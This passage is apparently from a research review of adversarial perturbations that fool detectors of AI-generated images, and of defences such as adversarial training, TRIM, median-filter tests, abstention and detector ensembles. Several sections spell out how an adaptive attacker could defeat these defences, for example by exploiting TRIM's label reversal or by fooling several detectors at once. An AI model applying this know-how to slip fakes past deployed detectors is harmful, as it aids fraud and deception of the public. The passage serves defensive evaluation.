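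The measures differ as well. If a perturbation lowers every score by the same large amount, all fakes pass as real and all photographs are still labelled real, so De Rosa and colleagues would record a success rate of 50%. Eddoubi and colleagues, who measure the fall in AUROC, would record 0% because the order of the scores has not changed. If the perturbation instead moves fakes and photographs towards each other by equal amounts, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a success rate of 46% corresponds to a fall in AUROC of about 44%. De Rosa and colleagues found that cross-family errors lean towards one label, so their 46% may be compatible with the single-digit percentages in RAID.

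RAID's larger budgets may account for some of the remaining differences.

Corvi and colleagues' detector avoids early downsampling and Wang and colleagues' does not, so De Rosa and colleagues' findings imply that perturbations should not transfer from one to the other. RAID contradicts this, reporting transfer success rates of 99.3% at 16/255 and 99.1% at 8/255. The reason may be that Eddoubi and colleagues retrained both detectors on fakes that had been compressed to match real images from the web. Compression removes fine detail, so the two detectors may have learned to rely on the same lower frequencies. Comparing their noise spectra could test this.

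### More steps

Extra iterations help little when the target is unknown. Mavali and colleagues compared 5, 10 and 20 steps of PGD and found average AUROCs of 0.810, 0.810 and 0.808 on the targets. With steps of 2/255, four steps are enough to reach the budget of 8/255. Further steps refine the perturbation for the surrogate, which doesn't necessarily make it work better on the target.

This comparison is weakened by a discrepancy with the main experiment, where 10 steps on the same collection of images gave an average AUROC of 0.586. The setup of the step test must have differed in some way that made the attack weaker. Eddoubi and colleagues' results independently support the conclusion, since going from 10 to 30 steps changed the success rate of their combined attack by at most 4.6 points. Step size mattered more. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a step size of 0.01 gave a success rate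 of 64.8%, while a step size of 0.05, which is larger than the budget, gave 40.1%.

### Compression, resizing and blur

Processing an image can weaken a perturbation, but it can also remove the traces that detectors need. Experiments must therefore compare attacked images with clean ones processed the same way. Mavali and colleagues did this with two simulated levels of damage. They did not upload images to real platforms, partly because of the platforms' terms of service and partly because platforms can change their processing at any time.

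Medium processing, which they consider closest to ordinary social-media handling, shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies JPEG compression at quality 50. High processing blurs the image, shrinks it to 50%, compresses it at quality 20 and adds noise. The table gives the average AUROC over four detectors and three datasets. Each perturbation was generated on a single surrogate with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

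| | No processing | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Attacked images | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Loss due to the attack | 0.387 | 0.225 | 0.101 |

Medium processing removed about two fifths of the damage. Under high processing, attacked images were only slightly harder to classify than clean ones, mainly because the detectors already did badly on clean images. A reader who looked only at the attacked images would wrongly conclude that high processing makes little difference to the attack.

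Some other difference between the clean and attacked images, rather than the perturbation, may explain some or all of the remaining loss of 0.101. Mavali and colleagues' query attack was much weaker than PGD on unprocessed images, with an average AUROC of 0.738, but the two were almost equal under high processing, at 0.571 and 0.565. The query attack's perturbations had a PSNR of 49.5 dB, or less than one grey level per value, so they seem unlikely to survive strong compression and added noise of about 25 grey levels.

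Results also differed widely between pairs of detectors, which the averages don't show. After medium processing, perturbations computed on Corvi and colleagues' detector still kept the AUROC of Chen and colleagues' CNN-based detector at 0.055, compared with 0.804 on clean images processed the same way. With perturbations computed on Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector, the AUROC of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector recovered from 0.180 to 0.615.

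Eddoubi and colleagues found a similar difference between detector families in a supplementary test at 16/255. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success of their combined attack on CLIP-based detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%, but hardly changed its success on CNN-based detectors. Part of this difference comes from how they measured success. They compared compressed attacked images with uncompressed clean ones, so any harm that compression did to a detector counts as attack success.

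The result is still surprising because JPEG compression discards high frequencies first, and De Rosa and colleagues found that adversarial noise against CLIP-based detectors is concentrated at lower frequencies. That noise should survive compression better, not worse. Sign steps and averaged gradients may produce noise with a different spectrum from l2-PGD's, and nobody appears to have repeated the compression test with l2-PGD.

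Stronger resizing removed more of the perturbation. When Eddoubi and colleagues shrank images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, the attack's success rate on Chen and colleagues' CLIP-based detector fell from 97.6% to 4.4%. The comparison was with unprocessed clean images, so any errors caused by the resizing itself would count towards the success rate. Since the rate was so low, the resizing can have done little harm to that detector. The success rate on Corvi and colleagues' detector was still 60.9%, but the resizing may have caused much of that.

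An attacker can prepare for image processing by averaging over altered copies of the image. Mavali and colleagues combined random resizing with gradients from several surrogates, and the average AUROC stayed below 0.1 after medium processing. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes attacks that change only bands of the image, like those that hold the text in memes. The attacks were tested with resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion. Detectors with an AUROC of about 0.99 on clean images became much less accurate, and their wrong answers often had high confidence scores.

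### Deployed detectors

Some commercial detectors have also proved vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

None of these experiments documents anyone outside research using such a perturbation against a deployed detector, but that does not mean such use is rare. Mavali and colleagues cite an FBI figure of nearly $893 million in reported losses from AI-related complaints in 2025. The scams they describe use fake profiles, cloned voices, forged documents and realistic videos, and do not depend on adversarial perturbations.

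## Experiments with defences

Most of the detectors in these experiments had no protection. Researchers have tried to protect detectors by training them on attacked images, filtering the input, letting the detector abstain and combining detectors. Some report robust accuracy above 90%, but this is weak evidence of robustness if the attack wasn't designed to counter the defence. An adaptive attack targets the whole protected system, including any filter or rejection rule. Attacks of this kind exposed the weakness of Yun and colleagues' protected classifier.

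The attack's norm also matters, because robustness to L-infinity attacks guarantees robustness only to very small L2 perturbations. None of the studies of protected detectors described below used L2-PGD.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbations that most increase the current network's loss, and the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. This approximately solves the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues formulated. Each weight update treats the perturbations as fixed, although new weights would change which perturbations are worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth losses and exact maxima. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.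 To train against L2 attacks, the developer only has to use the L2 version of PGD in the inner loop.

Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch for CIFAR-10, each with its own forward and backward pass. Their network, which kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of L-infinity PGD, reached 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Small networks trained this way sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate.

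Robustness can carry over from one norm to another. Their MNIST network, trained only against L-infinity attacks, also kept fairly good accuracy under L2 attacks with budgets of up to 4.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A stronger attack might have lowered that accuracy, as is always possible with PGD results.

### Conflicting results on detectors

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about adversarial training for synthetic-image detectors. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found that it usually left detectors no better than random guessing. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan et al., 2025) found that it restored almost all the accuracy lost to attacks, especially when combined with DIRE's diffusion reconstruction error.

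| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ProGAN and GenImage collections, with varied scenes and objects | Five collections of faces, three real and two synthetic |
| Detectors | Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, UnivFD, FreqNet, NPR | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, DIRE |
| Training loss | Attacked images only (PGD training), plus two variants | Clean and attacked images, weighted equally |
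| Training budget (L-infinity, 0 to 1) | 8/255, with smaller budgets for one detector | Not given with the attack settings |
| Test attacks | PGD, AutoAttack and four others | PGD |

FreqNet looks for high-frequency patterns, and NPR examines the relations between neighbouring pixels.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the loss under PGD training stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a detector that gives every image a 50% probability of being synthetic. The ResNet-50 trained on ProGAN images had 50.6% accuracy on clean images and 49.9% under PGD. Training with smaller perturbation budgets of 4/255, 2/255 or 1/255 did not help, although they tried this only with that detector and collection.

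UnivFD failed differently on ProGAN images. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, it kept 95.5% accuracy on clean images but had 0% under PGD. If Zhang and colleagues kept CLIP frozen, as is usual for UnivFD, the training could not have made CLIP's features less sensitive to the attack.

They explain the failure in terms of mutual information, which measures how much a detector's internal features reveal about the correct label. Their estimate of this information stayed near zero during adversarial training for synthetic-image detection. But with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the estimate equals ln 2 (about 0.69) minus the loss, so a value near zero only means that the loss stayed near 0.69 and does not explain why. Their comparison with a dog-versus-cat classifier is more informative. The same ResNet-50 architecture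 did not collapse on that task, so neither its size nor the use of two classes can fully explain the failure.

The training mixture may be part of the explanation. Suppose every image's score is a distance m on the correct side of the threshold, an attack can move it by s, and training can only scale all scores by a common factor. If attacked images make up a share w of the loss, the best factor is zero whenever ws ≥ m, and the detector then gives every image a probability of 50%. This happens as soon as the attack can flip the label (s ≥ m) when training uses only attacked images, but requires s ≥ 2m when it uses an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. With the equal mixture and s between m and 2m, the detector stays accurate on clean images and fails on attacked ones, much like UnivFD with TRADES.

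A gentler mixture could therefore explain why Sun and colleagues' training converged, but not why their detectors became robust. Their ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD was 0% before adversarial training and between 70.8% and 99.98% afterwards, depending on the collection. Its clean accuracy stayed above 99.7% on four collections and fell to 82.5% on the fifth.

The choice of images is a better explanation. Collections of faces can differ in framing, resolution and style, and a detector that tells them apart by these coarse differences can withstand larger perturbations than one that relies on faint traces. But it may not recognise synthetic images in general. After ordinary training on one real and one synthetic collection, Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly classified 94.4% of photographs from another collection, CelebA. After adversarial training, it classified only 1.6% correctly and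 labelled almost all the others synthetic.

Sun and colleagues report a similar result for images other than faces, where adversarial training made the detector give the same answer regardless of the image. On one collection, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.62% with and without an attack. The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

The results for DIRE are harder to trust. With adversarial training, DIRE was at least 99.9% accurate under attack on all five face collections. But in the published training algorithm, PGD runs before the diffusion reconstruction and takes no gradient through it. If the test attacks worked the same way, they were not adapted to DIRE. Some results suggest that they were weak. In one test on non-face images, DIRE with adversarial training classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and 99.4% of attacked ones. A competent attack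 cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' L-infinity attack, which uses gradients through the reconstruction, defeated DIRE without adversarial training, but nobody appears to have run it on the adversarially trained version.

Starting from a robust pretrained network has not solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tested UnivFD with a version of CLIP adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On ProGAN images, the detector's accuracy fell from 81.0% without an attack to 3.4% under PGD at 8/255, twice the training budget. Its accuracy was 76.7% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, but this does not demonstrate L2 robustness, because that attack has no fixed budget. Assessing L2 robustness would require the norms of the successful perturbations.

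### Training against transferred attacks

For their 2026 benchmark, Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors of manipulated faces from scratch on 80% clean and 20% attacked images. The detectors' average AUROC on clean images changed little: it was between 0.943 and 0.955, depending on the training method, compared with 0.954 without adversarial training. On a second collection, the average rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829.

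The table gives the average percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified. The test attacks were PGD, the one-step sign method and Diao and colleagues' FPBA, all with an L-infinity budget of 9/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attacked images used in training | Same collection, same architecture | Same collection, other architecture | New collection, same architecture | New collection, other architecture |
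|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, computed on all five detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| FPBA, computed on all five detectors | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

Training on varied attacks helped a great deal within the original collection. On the new collection, most methods made the detectors slightly worse under attack, and the best one reduced errors by only a few points.

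Serrano and colleagues computed all test perturbations on the original detectors, before adversarial training, so no attack was adapted to the protected detectors and even the 1.1% is not a white-box result. Detectors trained on PGD images misclassified at most 0.3% of images under PGD but up to 42.7% under the one-step method. Both attacks had the same budget, so a detector robust to every perturbation within it would have resisted both. The protected detectors had apparently learned to handle the particular noise that PGD produces on the original detectors.

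### Reversing suspicious decisions

As an alternative to adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues propose TRIM, which adds two checks to an existing detector without retraining it. It exploits the tendency of attacks to make a detector either unusually certain or unusually uncertain. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the probability p that the image is synthetic and the entropy H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = 0.5.
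2. If H is outside a fixed range, treat the image as attacked and reverse the detector's label.
3. Otherwise, blur the image slightly, crop and resize it at random, mirror it, and run the detector again.
4. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it exceeds a threshold, reverse the original label. Otherwise, keep it.

For the ResNet-50, the entropy range is 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1, so step 2 accepts raw scores with an absolute value between about 3.9 and 38. The divergence threshold is 1. An image that reaches step 4 already has a confident label, and step 4 reverses that label if its probability for the altered copy is below about 37%.

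Across four detectors and six attacks, TRIM averaged 92.0% robust accuracy on ProGAN images and 84.0% on GenImage. The next-best defences were 33.9 and 28.9 percentage points lower. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 98.9% on ProGAN and from 95.5% to 89.6% on GenImage. All the attacks except Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The main attacks did not take TRIM into account, and in some cases they revealed the correct label. A ResNet-50 with TRIM, trained on ProGAN images and tested on GenImage, correctly classified 54.8% of clean images and 100% of images attacked with PGD. PGD pushes each image away from its true label, and TRIM reverses the result. An attacker would have no reason to alter a fake that the detector already classifies as real.

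Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks that they call adaptive: PGD with a budget of 1/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack with a margin of κ = 0. Both are meant to keep the entropy close to that of clean images. With the entropy check alone, average accuracy was between 14.0% and 36.8%, depending on the detector and the images. The full method raised it to between 57.8% and 91.5%.

These attacks address the first check but not the second. A fully adaptive attacker would aim for a score inside the ResNet-50's accepted range, such as −10, and average the loss over blurred, cropped and mirrored copies so that the copies cross the threshold too. The attack should be simpler for FreqNet and NPR, because there TRIM only mirrors the image and makes no random changes. The attacker would need a perturbation that works on both the image and its mirror image.

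TRIM's reversal rule also creates a weakness. An attacker could push a fake's score further in the synthetic direction, above 38, and TRIM would then label the image real. Zhang and colleagues report no such attack, so TRIM's robustness to an attacker who knows how it works is unproven under either norm.

### Filtering the image

Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the detector. DiffPure, for example, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure reduced accuracy on clean images to between 49.8% and 66.9%, probably because denoising also alters the traces that detectors rely on.

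Another option is to use the filter only to find out whether someone has attacked the image. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a test with a median filter T, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The test measures the change in the detector's raw score:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)|.

A large change in the score after filtering suggests an attack, because the filter disrupts a finely tuned perturbation more than it disrupts an ordinary picture. In a pilot with a linear layer on CLIP, the average change was 31.06 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. The test has to use raw scores, because converting them to probabilities and back introduced rounding that reduced the average change for attacked images from 31.06 to 0.30.

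The test worked best with EFFORT, a CLIP-based detector. Its AUROC for separating attacked from clean images was 0.98 on the researchers' own attacked images and between 0.81 and 0.89 on three other groups. After JPEG compression at quality 80, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. At quality 70 and below, no version of the test was useful, which is a serious limitation for images from social media.

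Two earlier attempts in the same project did well in small pilots but failed later. One compared the responses of eight detectors to cropped copies and achieved an AUROC of 0.98. But it also responded to compression, and in deployment it wrongly flagged an estimated 87% of heavily compressed images. The other checked for unusual internal features. It separated attacked images perfectly in a pilot with 100 images per group, but detected none of the researchers' 1,002 attacked images in the full test.

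All the attacks used L-infinity budgets between 2/255 and 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, and none was adapted to the filter. An adaptive attacker could lower f(x) and f(T(x)) together, so that filtering would barely change the score. The researchers acknowledge that a perturbation designed against EFFORT might evade both the detector and the test.

### Declining to answer

A detector can avoid some errors by abstaining, as the method in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* does when a known generator can closely reproduce the image. For each generator, the method works backwards from the image to the noise that would have produced it, then generates the image again from that noise. It compares the two images in pixels, structure, perceptual similarity and content, and combines the results into an authenticity score, which is low when the images match closely.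 It certifies the original image only if the score reaches the threshold for every generator, and otherwise abstains.

The attacker in this study knows the method, the generators and the thresholds, so the researchers calibrated the thresholds on synthetic images they had attacked to raise the authenticity score itself. These attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This calibration raised the threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 0.0365 to 0.038. Attacks with the same budget reduced the accuracy of all 20 conventional detectors in the comparison to below 2%.

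Another experiment simulated an attacker who generates 100 images, picks the one with the highest score and then runs PGD on it. PGD raised the score only from 0.0148 to 0.0154. This is the most adaptive evaluation of the defences discussed here, but it may still underestimate an attacker because the gradients come from an approximation of the reconstruction process and the search covered only one prompt.

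The experiments also included no tests with an L2 budget, and larger changes may be enough to obtain a certificate. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels gave a score of 0.0366, just above the original threshold and below the stricter one. On a 512 × 512 image, this noise has an L2 norm of about 87 on the 0-to-1 scale, far above the maximum of 27.8 under the L-infinity budget. The noise is visible, but an optimised perturbation might need a much smaller norm.

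The method also becomes less useful as generators improve, because it abstains on more images. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 were hard enough for a 2022 generator to reproduce that the method could certify them, compared with between 55 and 79 for generators from 2024. The method takes 11.67 seconds per image for each generator, so it suits checking a disputed picture better than screening a whole platform. An attacker can also perturb a genuine photograph to make the method abstain, although this would not produce a false certificate.

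### Combining detectors

Perturbations computed on a single detector usually transfer poorly between CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors, under both L2 and L-infinity limits, which favours using the two types of detector together. If an operator flags an image whenever either detector classifies it as synthetic, the second detector would often catch a fake made to fool the first.

Flagging an image as fake when either detector does increases false alarms and makes real-to-fake attacks easier, because the attacker needs to fool only one detector. If each detector flags 5% of real images, the pair flags between 5% and 10%. The team that ran the median-filter test used such a pair in a competition, with an extra rule that flagged images when both detectors gave only slightly raised scores. The pair caught 99.4% of the organisers' fakes but correctly classified only 43% and 57% of the images in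 two sets of real pictures. The team attributes these errors to the extra rule's low threshold. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then get a fake accepted as real by fooling only one of them.

Against an attacker with access to both detectors, the combination adds little protection under L2. Suppose both scores are linear, and the smallest perturbations that fool the two detectors separately have norms r₁ and r₂. If the gradients are at right angles, neither perturbation affects the other detector's score, so the attacker can add them together. The norm of the sum is

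√(r₁² + r₂²).

If two detectors can each be fooled by a perturbation of norm r and their gradients are at right angles, fooling both takes an estimated norm of only 1.41r. More generally, the estimate is r/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the gradients, so the second detector adds substantial protection only if the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Fooling twelve equally robust detectors with gradients at right angles to one another would require a norm of 3.5r. De Rosa and colleagues' detectors all failed at ε = 8 (probably on the 0-to-1 scale), so the estimate for a pair of them is at most 11.3 if their gradients are at right angles. Nobody appears to have tested these estimates with l2-PGD.

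L-infinity attacks on several detectors at once have succeeded. The same competition team optimised each perturbation against twelve detectors, and the resulting images evaded each one at least 83% of the time. In the competition, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and other participants' detectors 57.6% of the time, though some may have evaded detection without any perturbation. The lower rate against participants' detectors suggests that a combination of detectors works better if the attacker does not know all of them, but only until the attacker finds a close enough substitute for the unknown ones.
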